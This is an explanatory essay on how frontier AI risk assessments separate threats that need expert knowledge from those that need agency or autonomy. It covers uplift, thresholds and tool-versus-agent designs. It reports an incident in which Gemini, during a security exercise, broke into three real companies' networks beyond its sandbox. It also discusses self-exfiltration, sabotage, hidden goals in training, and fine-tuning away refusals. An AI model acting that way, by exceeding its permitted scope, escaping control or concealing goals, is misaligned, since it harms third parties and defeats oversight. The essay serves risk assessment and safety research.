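# Which AI risks depend on expert knowledge, which on agency, and how assessments change with autonomy

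## What expert knowledge, agency and autonomy mean in a risk assessment

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe the harms from an AI model could be. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, assess them at points during development and before release. Government institutes and independent evaluators also run assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, developers and officials. It puts risk assessment first among its research areas because the results determine whether systems that cost billions of dollars go into use.

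Assessors of severe risk ask what a person could do with a model's expert knowledge, say of chemistry, virology or breaking into computers. Often in the same document, they also ask what the model could do by acting on its own, whether for its user or against the user's wishes. The two questions require different tests and different safeguards, but there are still no settled terms for distinguishing them.

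### One model in two settings

A chemist could use a language model in two ways. In the first, the chemist types questions into a chat window, such as why a reaction gives so little product or which solvent to try next. The chemist judges whether the model's answers are right and does everything outside the chat window. In the second, the chemist gives the same model a terminal (a program for typing commands to a computer), the credentials for the laboratory's accounts, and a week to improve the yield. The model can now search the literature, write and run a simulation, use error messages to fix the code, and order a reagent. The chemist might check its work only at the end of the week.

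The model's weights are the same in both settings. Weights are the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts them, and they contain whatever the model has learnt about chemistry. Only the setup around the model has changed. It now has tools, credentials that give it permissions, and repeated turns, so the result of one step feeds the next. It also has less supervision, since nobody reads each command before it runs.

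A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with its tools, instructions, permissions and surrounding software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns is called scaffolding, or a scaffold.

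A scaffold can turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking a sequence of actions and using the results of each to choose the next. Definitions vary. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that people apply the word to everything from single-step prompt-and-response programs to multi-step customer support. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses a loose list of properties, such as reaching a goal without precise instructions and affecting the world with little human mediation. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. It is better to leave oversight out of the definition used in a risk assessment, because the assessment has to determine how much oversight there is.

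An affordance is something the deployment lets the system do, such as reach the internet, run code or spend money. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), capability has an absolute limit, and how close a system comes to it depends partly on its affordances. The same weights can therefore give quite different results in different deployments. In a chat window, the model gets one attempt at the simulation and cannot see whether it ran, whereas with a terminal it can try forty times. An assessor who tested the model only in the chat window would have a sound finding for that setting but would learn very little about how the model performs with a terminal.

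Affordances also change the kind of harm a system can cause. Earlier concerns about language models focused on harmful or inaccurate text. An agent can also act, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, observes that it can act on a malicious instruction only when it has a tool to act with. The study distinguishes tools that only perceive from tools that change something, and treats the move from the first to the second as one factor that amplifies risk. For example, reading a supplier's catalogue and placing an order are different affordances, even if both go through the same website.

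### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the ability to plan and act toward a goal over many steps, and it need not involve a mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it solely by observable behaviour, as continuing to steer toward a particular outcome despite obstacles. "Translate this text" is an instruction for a tool, whereas "conduct this research project" leaves the system to choose how to proceed. Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives it three components, including goal-directedness and intelligence, and counts knowledge as part of intelligence. On this account expert knowledge is part of agency, so an assessor may not be able to separate cleanly the risks that depend on one from those that depend on the other.

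Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a human directing or approving its actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue against using the word interchangeably with "agency", as people often do. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with no one watching. In the other, an agent has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. An everyday case of the first is a script that copies files every night unsupervised, and an everyday case of the second is a skilled coding agent that must get approval before each command.

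Scales of supervision predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation through the levels of driving automation. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are defined by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy can vary on its own, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and computer the same and always ask the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

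| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises pages and completes code on request | Plans the work and invokes or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the other tasks, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Comments, requests changes, can pause the work |
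| 4 | Approver | Does the whole task, stopping for obstacles and consequential actions | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The scale records how a developer designed the agent, but people can use it differently. A level 5 system still provides logs, but if nobody opens them, it runs with no review at all. Feng and colleagues worry about users who approve without reading, and an approver who clicks yes to everything has in effect moved the system from level 4 to level 5. Feng and colleagues also compare an agent that can earn money unaided with one that first needs a single click from its user. The second would look safer in tests of unaided performance, though in practice the two pose similar risks.

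Mitchell and colleagues use a different scale, based on how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model picks between branches, chooses which function to run, decides whether to continue, and finally writes and runs new code. They conclude that risk to people rises with the control a user cedes, and that developers should not build the top level. But their scale mixes agency with autonomy, since a system that writes its own code could still wait for a person to approve each run. Separating the two matters in practice because a customer can remove an approval step by changing a setting, and an assessment that had counted on that step would then be wrong even though the system's abilities had not changed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds the same distinction into a governance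 scheme in which an agent's capability level informs, but does not determine, the autonomy its operator allows it.

Methods for measuring autonomy lag behind its definitions. Most evaluations rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes, and so record what an agent can finish alone. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The evaluators first run the agent without help. If it misses a set success rate, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on up to full direction, and they assign the level at which it first succeeds. This fits a little awkwardly with their definition of autonomy as a choice by the designer, because the least help an agent needs is a measure of its ability. An assessor needs to know both that minimum and the level of autonomy the designer chose.

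### Uplift, pathways and thresholds

Expertise is dual-use when the same knowledge can be used for both legitimate work and harm. Much of chemistry and biology is dual-use, as is finding software flaws, which both defenders and attackers do. Assessors therefore ask about uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of causing a given harm compared with the tools they had before. Asking only whether a model has dangerous knowledge is of limited use, since libraries contain such knowledge too. Uplift depends on the person. An answer that saves a professor ten minutes may get a beginner past a step that would otherwise have ended the attempt.

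How much uplift a model provides also depends on the baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares against a world without generative AI. Neither baseline includes rival chatbots, so help that one of them already provides still counts as uplift. Both companies take rival models into account later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

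A threat pathway is the chain of steps that leads from a model's capability to a specific severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it can identify such a pathway and can measure abilities that follow it. The harm must also be severe, beyond what anyone could do with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the company has since begun to rewrite, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

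A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a new decision. Google sets its thresholds by analysing the pathways to a harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI says its thresholds cover what a system could "help someone do or might be able to do on its own", which addresses both of the assessor's questions. OpenAI's safeguards are divided similarly, with some against malicious users and others against misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what people intended. A malicious user can also give the task to an agent, in which case the assessor has to answer both questions together.

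In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". This finding combines expertise (finding and exploiting the flaws), affordances (the tools and access) and autonomy (working without step-by-step guidance).

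### The steps of an assessment

Developers divide the work under different headings, but the order is much the same.

1. Describe the system. Results can depend heavily on configuration, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks evaluators to record the version, the environment, the task, the way they drew out the model's abilities, and what counted as success. For the chemist's second setting, the record would include the credentials, the week and the Friday visit.

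2. Identify the threat pathways. The assessor writes down how this system could contribute to a severe harm, who or what would take each step, and which steps are hard today.

3. Measure capability. OpenAI tests with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and still treats any single result as a lower bound. Google adds scaffolding and extra computation to anticipate the systems that people are likely to build with the model. For agents, many evaluators also report a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate.

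4. Consider opportunity and propensity. Opportunity comes from affordances and gaps in supervision. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends asking whether the task needs each affordance and which actions the affordance could enable, then narrowing it through permissions: the chemist might let the system fill an order form and keep the power to submit it. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures it by placing models in working roles where a dangerous capability is within reach, so that the outcome reflects the model's choice rather than its skill.

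5. Compare the findings with the thresholds. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, to leave a safety buffer, because a model's successors may cross the line before the next full assessment.

6. Decide. The decision turns on residual risk, which is what remains once the safeguards are in place. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership approves or rejects. A model at the lower threshold, High, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment; one at Critical needs them during development too. Judgement enters here whatever the numbers, and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

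7. Reassess. Google looks again when a later version of a model has gained enough capability to undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI also looks again when deployment conditions change so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, and its examples include significant new features. Giving the chemist's model a terminal and a week could well qualify, although the weights are the same. Internal use counts as well: OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate protections for research, for use inside the company and for release to the public.

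## Sorting threats by what they require from the model

After listing the threat pathways, the assessor works out what each one requires from the model. Some pathways require knowledge that few people have, while others require a system that can act but only ordinary knowledge. It is best to work this out before anyone builds an evaluation, because it affects which tests are worth running and which safeguards would block the pathway.

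### Two questions for each pathway

Two questions give a rough sort. They are an aid to thinking and have no standing as an established standard.

- The text-only question: could the harm still occur if the model only produced text and a human took every action? If not, the pathway needs agency.
- The look-up question: could the harm still occur if the model knew no more than a competent non-specialist can look up? If not, the pathway needs expertise.

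The two questions are whether the harm could still happen if the model lacked specialist knowledge, and whether it could still happen if the model lacked tools. If only removing the knowledge prevents the harm, the threat requires expertise alone. If only removing the tools prevents it, the threat requires agency alone. If removing either one prevents it, the threat requires both, and if removing neither does, it requires neither. Threats that require neither can still do plenty of damage, as when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write ten thousand polite emails and gains speed and volume.

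An assessor should remove expert knowledge and agency from the model together before placing a threat in the "neither" group, because either one may be enough to enable the harm. Suppose an unskilled person wants to get into a company whose passwords have leaked. A knowledgeable chat model could talk the person through it, and an agent with ordinary knowledge could do it alone. Removing only one capability would not prevent the break-in, but the person might fail if the model had neither.

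The answers also depend on how precisely the assessor describes the harm. "A cyberattack" is too loose because it covers both a single break-in, where a person can type the commands, and hundreds of break-ins in a night, which are too many for a person to type. The table below splits some threats for this reason.

| Pathway | Possible with text only? | Possible with look-up knowledge? | Needs | Reason |
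|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person gets help producing a known pathogen | Yes | No | Expertise | People do the laboratory work. The model matters for guidance that a non-specialist could not find and apply. |
| The model finds a software flaw and a person exploits it | Yes | No | Expertise | Finding new flaws in well-tested software takes specialist skill, but a person can run the attack. |
| A system finds and exploits flaws in many networks at once | No | No | Both | The flaws are in no manual, and people could not direct every step at that speed. |
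| Self-exfiltration from a badly guarded server | No | Yes | Agency | The system must do the copying itself. With a password left in a file, that takes little skill. |
| Self-exfiltration from a well-guarded server | No | No | Both | The system must also get past defences that specialists built. |
| Automated AI research | No | No | Both | The system must choose experiments well, run them and act on the results. |
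| Sabotage inside an organisation | No | Yes | Agency | An agent with permission to edit records can corrupt them without special knowledge. |
| Mass persuasion, one conversation at a time | Yes | Probably | Neither | The text does the work, and its force seems to come mainly from volume. |

Several of these rows could be classified differently. Sabotage that expert reviewers would miss requires expertise as well as agency. Sabotage can also happen through text alone, as when a chat model gives an engineer subtly wrong advice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a model with few direct means of action can still have substantial influence if people or software act on its output. In AI research, a scientist can get useful ideas from a chat model, but Google expects any large acceleration to come more from models integrated into workflows than from a model alone.

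The effect of giving a model tools is clearest with software flaws. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares a chatbot that refuses to write malware with an agent that refuses to describe malware but will run a command that downloads and starts it. The agent is more dangerous, even though it gives away no knowledge. The same review cites AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, on which GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 48 to 55 per cent of the tasks when it had tools, without a jailbreak.

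### How far conversation alone can go

Persuasion is the row most open to argument, and there is now good experimental evidence on it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 online participants held 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

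The human persuaders included world-championship debaters, who could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. In the first two studies, the models moved opinion by about 13.9 points relative to the control group, 6.0 points more than the debaters did. Some debaters then used a coaching tool to practise against the model that had beaten them, but they still fell 4.1 points short. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, trailed by 5.9 points.

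In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

So text alone can have a large effect, which answers the text-only question for a single conversation. The look-up question is harder to answer. The models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and arrived after 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 conditions in the first two studies, the average number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in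 persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

A competent person with a search engine could presumably find many of those claims, but could not deliver 37 of them in 15 minutes. Persuasion therefore probably belongs under "neither". This is uncertain because the constraint changed length and speed together, and a correlation over 13 conditions cannot rule out that some skill in choosing the arguments also mattered.

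The effect of a mass campaign is less certain. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid, and they spent a median of 14 minutes on the conversation. A campaign would have to win that attention itself. A political party or platform that already has an audience would need the model only to hold conversations. Someone without an audience would need a system with the agency to open accounts, get past identity checks, find people and contact them repeatedly.

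### Other ways of sorting

Published schemes classify risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions. The "entity" dimension, which is close to the text-only question, covers whether a risk comes from humans, AI or a combination, with degrees of autonomy in between. The paper labels chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "humans" and sudden loss of control "AI". It labels cyber offence "variable" because an attack can take place entirely on computers and could in theory run without any human involvement.

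The other three risks (gradual loss of control, environmental harm and geopolitical conflict) are also "variable". Since four of the six risks have no fixed answer, the categories are probably too broad for the question. Chin concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that each pathway in the paper shows only one scenario. The scheme also has no dimension for specialist knowledge. Its nearest equivalent, "competency", describes whether the harm comes from a model succeeding at something people do not want or failing at something they do want.

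Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned with failure, and they sort risks as well as ranking agents by level. They examine how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some risks are inherent in the base model and therefore exist at every level. Autonomy amplifies others, and it brings both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency and assistiveness. The risk to accuracy is both inherent and amplified. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone uses it, but in an agent it can lead to the wrong choice of tool, and the error then compounds over later steps. The risks to privacy, safety and security are classed as amplified but not inherent.

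The categories "inherent" and "amplified" correspond poorly to expertise and agency. The inherent risks in this scheme are mostly faults, such as false information, inconsistency and bias. A model with perfect knowledge of chemistry would do well on accuracy and could still help a poisoner. The two-question procedure has the opposite weakness, since it works best for harms that need a capable model and helps little with blunders. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an agent that could drain a bank account it has access to. The procedure would correctly classify this as "agency only", but would not show whether the cause was an attacker, a mistake or a badly worded instruction. The classification by Mitchell and colleagues is also a matter of judgement. They based it on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and did not measure how fast any risk grows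 with autonomy.

Google's division matters more in practice, because the company bases its safeguards on it. It separates misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, from machine-learning research and misalignment. The latter two were separate domains until the April 2026 version of the framework merged them, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses misuse separately.

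Google sorts threats by where the danger comes from, though the result resembles a split between expertise and agency. In misuse, the danger comes from a threat actor, who may well use the model as an agent. Google treats agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding as "cross-cutting capabilities" that matter to the whole assessment. The division affects where safeguards apply. For misuse, Google requires its deployment safeguards to be adequate before external release. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires this before high-risk use inside the company, since a misaligned system could do harm without reaching a customer. Asking whether a threat requires expertise or agency cannot replace this division, because an assessor who knows that a pathway needs agency still has to ask whose purpose the agent would serve.

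### Two hard cases

In a hypothetical case, a chat model with no tools plans an eight-month fraud. Each evening the user types in what happened that day, and each morning they follow the instructions in the reply. A human takes every action, so the answer to the text-only question is yes. The procedure classifies the case under expertise, or under "neither" if a layperson could look up everything the plan uses.

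A chat model seems to exercise agency even when the user carries out every step, because its replies set the intermediate goals and change the plan when something fails, which is most of what agency means. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) uses a definition of action that ranges from uttering a word to moving a robotic arm, so the chat model's replies already count as actions under that definition.

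Osogami proposes regulating agents by limiting how many consecutive actions they may take autonomously. Osogami argues that developers can spot and exclude a single harmful action, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. In its simplest form, the rule allows an agent to take T consecutive steps if sequences of up to T−1 steps are known to carry very low risk. In the fraud, the model never takes more than one unsupervised step if the user judges each instruction on its merits, but the sequence lasts eight months if the user merely obeys.

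There is little evidence that people will obey a model for that long. Osogami points to lawyers whose filings cited court cases invented by ChatGPT, and to a woman who lost €830,000 to a fraud that used AI-generated photographs and news articles. These cases show that people act on what AI systems produce, but neither involved a model directing a plan over months. An assessor can still cover the possibility by asking whether the person could have planned and corrected the operation without the model. If not, the pathway needs agency even though the model has no tools, and the assessor should test the model's long-range planning.

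The opposite difficulty arises with a self-spreading program that moves between computers using only passwords that people have leaked or never changed. It needs no specialist knowledge and spreads without a human, so the procedure puts it under "agency only". But it may have hardly any agency either, since computer worms have spread for decades by repeating a fixed routine. The text-only question identifies threats that need unattended action, which an automatic program can provide just as an agent can.

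If a fixed script could do the same job, AI adds little and the pathway is a matter for conventional computer security. The program needs agency if it has to examine each new machine, work out why an attempt failed and try something else. Such a system may need little expertise, as an incident with Google's Gemini showed. During a 2026 security exercise, Gemini was instructed to steal information from fictional companies, three of which shared names with real ones, and it broke into the real companies' networks. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, it guessed the password in one case and found working passwords in a public database in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time. Nothing spread, but a patient amateur would have had enough skill to break in the same way.

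Stuxnet, the worm that Chin uses as a historical parallel for cyber offence, combined expertise and autonomy differently. It reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant out of action. Its makers had the expertise and built it into the program before releasing it. If a group used AI to write a similar worm today, the assessor would need to look at the help the AI gave during the writing. That is a question about expertise, even though the finished worm would run by itself.

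### Whether the worst threats need both

A critic could accept all this and still think the sorting pointless, because the threats that matter most need both expert knowledge and agency, and an assessor learns nothing if every severe threat falls under "both". This objection has considerable support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that agency is not risky in itself but becomes dangerous in combination with other capabilities. Combined with deception, for instance, it makes long manipulation campaigns possible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, capability and autonomy reinforce each other, since better planning makes autonomous action more effective. In Chin's example of sudden loss of control, a superintelligent system creates bioweapons and builds drones, so the same paper attributes a danger to humans under one heading and to an AI under another.

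The answer is to sort pathways rather than whole domains. Biology needs expertise and may one day involve agents at every stage. But the pathway in which a person gets help with a known pathogen needs only expertise from the model, so it stays open even if the developer removes all the model's tools. An assessor who classifies all of biology as needing both expertise and agency might wrongly count removing tools as a safeguard. Google's thresholds, with their minimal sets of capabilities, follow the same logic. Agency would make many expertise-only pathways more dangerous, but they don't require it.

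Sorting threats by pathway also shows where a defender has more options. When a pathway requires both expertise and agency, removing either one blocks it, at least in principle. For example, a company can let vetted people question a model with expert knowledge of software flaws while keeping the model off the open internet. When a pathway requires only expertise, the company has to restrict the knowledge itself or who can access it.

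The reply only partly answers the objection, because the ingredients can substitute for each other. An agent that lacks some piece of knowledge can search for it, and a knowledgeable model that lacks tools can find a willing human. An attacker blocked on one pathway may therefore switch to another. The critic is right about the total risk from a model, which depends on all the open pathways and on how easily people or systems can switch between them. But sorting threats by pathway is more useful for choosing tests and safeguards than giving a whole domain a single verdict.

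The same confusion affects the wider argument about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning, found eight speakers who held that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, and that the danger therefore comes from human misuse rather than autonomous AI. They disagreed with the pessimists partly over whether misuse replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it. It can do either, depending on the pathway. A person who asks a chat model for help with a pathogen needs no autonomous system, while a person who uses an agent to attack hundreds of networks supplies the malicious intent and relies on the agent to carry out the attack.

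## Deciding whether a model can be assessed as a tool that only answers

Tests of agency are slow and expensive, and a developer may ask an assessor to leave them out because its product only answers questions. Whether that is justified depends on why the model doesn't act. It may be unable to carry out a plan whatever software someone attaches to it, or it may be capable of doing so but sold without tools, which a customer can add later. The label "question-answering tool" fits both cases, so the assessor has to find out which applies.

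### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought it had assumed without argument that any very capable AI would be an agent. His alternative, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. The argument has four premises:

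1. Nearly all existing software works like this, or people can easily set it up to do so.
2. Choosing an action takes two steps. A program calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then does something with the result. An agent executes the action, while a tool displays it along with the reasons and the alternatives.
3. If programmers can separate the two steps in the code, they can write the display step and leave out execution.
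4. A program that only calculates and displays is not trying to bring anything about, so it has no reason to trick its user.

Karnofsky concluded that a tool with general intelligence would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. He was not highly confident in the idea behind the third premise, that intelligence always involves scoring options separately from acting on them.

The same calculation by a language model can serve a tool or an agent, as Karnofsky thought, but the separation between calculation and execution unexpectedly lies outside the network. The network contains no line of code for execution that an engineer could delete. It only produces the text of a command, which a chat window would display and a scaffold would run. Whoever controls the surrounding software therefore chooses whether the model serves as a tool or an agent, and that may not be the developer.

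The fourth premise has aged less well, because a language model can pick up goals in training that nobody wrote into it.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, starts from that problem to make a new case for non-agentic systems. It argues that dangerous agency requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together, so removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. It also argues that current training gives models goals. A model that learns to continue human text learns to imitate people, who have goals and sometimes deceive, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for outcomes. Finally, the paper argues that understanding does not require goals, since a scientist can predict what an agent will do without sharing its aims. A developer could therefore keep the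 intelligence, train the model without giving it goals and restrict its output to one narrow form.

The proposed system, called Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the observed data. It gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and can be stated briefly. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y, averaged over the theories. In symbols, with D for the data and T for a theory:

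P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T

Suppose two theories explain a chemist's results equally well. Under one, heating a mixture has a 90 per cent chance of releasing a toxic gas, and under the other the chance is 10 per cent. The inference machine should answer 50 per cent, whereas a conventionally trained network might settle on one theory and report that theory's figure too confidently. Each question has one correct probability given the data and the weight assigned to each theory, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for the effect it would have. It also keeps no memory between questions.

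A prediction can still change what it predicts, as when a forecast of an election result sways voters. The proposed remedy is to ask the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero's main result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prepare the training data so that "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are different statements. The predictor then has to explain what people wrote and is less likely to imitate it. The paper's other main requirement is that developers never reward a predictor in training, or choose between saved versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers.

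From these requirements and some further assumptions, they derive an upper limit of C × R on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. To illustrate with invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

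Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards it for doing so. Nobody has yet measured either value in a working system, and the data preparation exists only as a list of requirements. The limit covers only hidden goals, so an honest predictor could still miss a hazard that its data don't cover well enough.

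LawZero has also run experiments on conventional models. In one, listed on its *Recherche* page, researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers raise the possibility that a model could use similar signals to recognise that it is in training, which would matter if it had goals to hide.

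In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. So for now, a developer who calls a model a tool almost certainly means a conventional language model without tools attached.

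### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that economic pressure and performance both favour agents. A system is slower if a person has to read each answer before anything happens, so a program that advises a human share trader will lose to one that trades in milliseconds. Agents can also perform better because they can decide which observations to gather and which calculations to run. The chemist's model gained this advantage when it got a terminal.

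The same drift happens in ordinary computing. A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's original post, described writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act with as little human input as possible once they answer reliably. The administrator had learnt to do this safely only by making many errors, and still got surprises.

Karnofsky answered the point about gathering data by saying that a tool can report what further data it needs and why, and that people can drop individual review steps once those steps have proved reliable. But a tool gradually becomes an autonomous system as its users drop the review steps one by one. In response to the worry that people would build agents anyway to gain power, he proposed security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts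 that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems. It argues that probabilities can guide the choice of experiments without an agent, and that Scientist AI could act as a guardrail on the agents others build.

None of these replies gives a customer a reason to prefer the slower product. Branwen's argument is a reason to think someone will probably try to automate a useful model, but it can't show that a given model is an agent.

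### What a wrapper can and cannot add

A simple scaffold can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this as a way someone could misuse Scientist AI. A program prompts the model for what an agent would do next to reach a goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next prompt. The goal is written into the scaffold, and the model supplies the knowledge and judgement.

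Someone who favours assessing the model as a tool can reply that a model not trained to act will act badly. It may repeat a step that has just failed, or report success too early. Even small error rates compound over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will finish the task about 8 per cent of the time.

But a wrapper can correct some of these failures. If it recognises every failed step and allows one more try, success per step rises to 99.75 per cent and success on the whole task to about 88 per cent. This calculation assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. Often it isn't, because a model that misunderstands the problem will make the same mistake again, and a wrapper can't supply a different approach. The gain therefore varies with the model and the task, and an assessor has to measure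 it by running the same weights on the same tasks with and without the wrapper.

Scientist AI would be harder to wrap in an agent because it returns probabilities. Another program would have to propose actions, ask for the probability that each one achieves the goal, and execute the best one. This is Karnofsky's two-step procedure with execution added back. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not prevent such use, and their argument does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. If the argument holds, such an agent's goal would at least be in readable code instead of hidden in the weights, which helps a company that audits its own agents but does not stop an attacker who wrote the goal.

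Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on records of successful actions until it handles errors and long tasks better, an improvement that a wrapper cannot provide. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can do this, so the description "not trained to act" may no longer be true after release. They can also train away the model's refusals and run it without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

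### Assessing the system that others could build

The practical rule is to assess the most capable system that others could plausibly build from the model. Google aims for something close to this with scaffolded tests meant to cover systems that people "will likely" produce. That standard is slightly narrower, since it could leave out an unusual system built by one determined group. Google also warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own assessors do, and says evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google itself.

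What others could plausibly build depends largely on how they get access to the model.

| Access | What others can add | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | A person or script that carries out the replies | The model in a simple loop with basic tools |
| Programming interface | Tools, memory, repeated attempts, many copies at once | The model in the best available scaffold |
| Interface that allows further training | All of that, plus practice at acting | A version trained on agent tasks |
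| Published weights | All of that, with no monitoring and no refusals | A version trained on agent tasks and to stop refusing, with a generous computing budget |

"Plausibly" needs a limit, because otherwise the rule would rate every model as dangerous as anything that unlimited training could turn it into. A sensible limit is the point at which adapting this model would cost as much as starting from another available one. Beyond that point, the model adds little to what the builder could already do.

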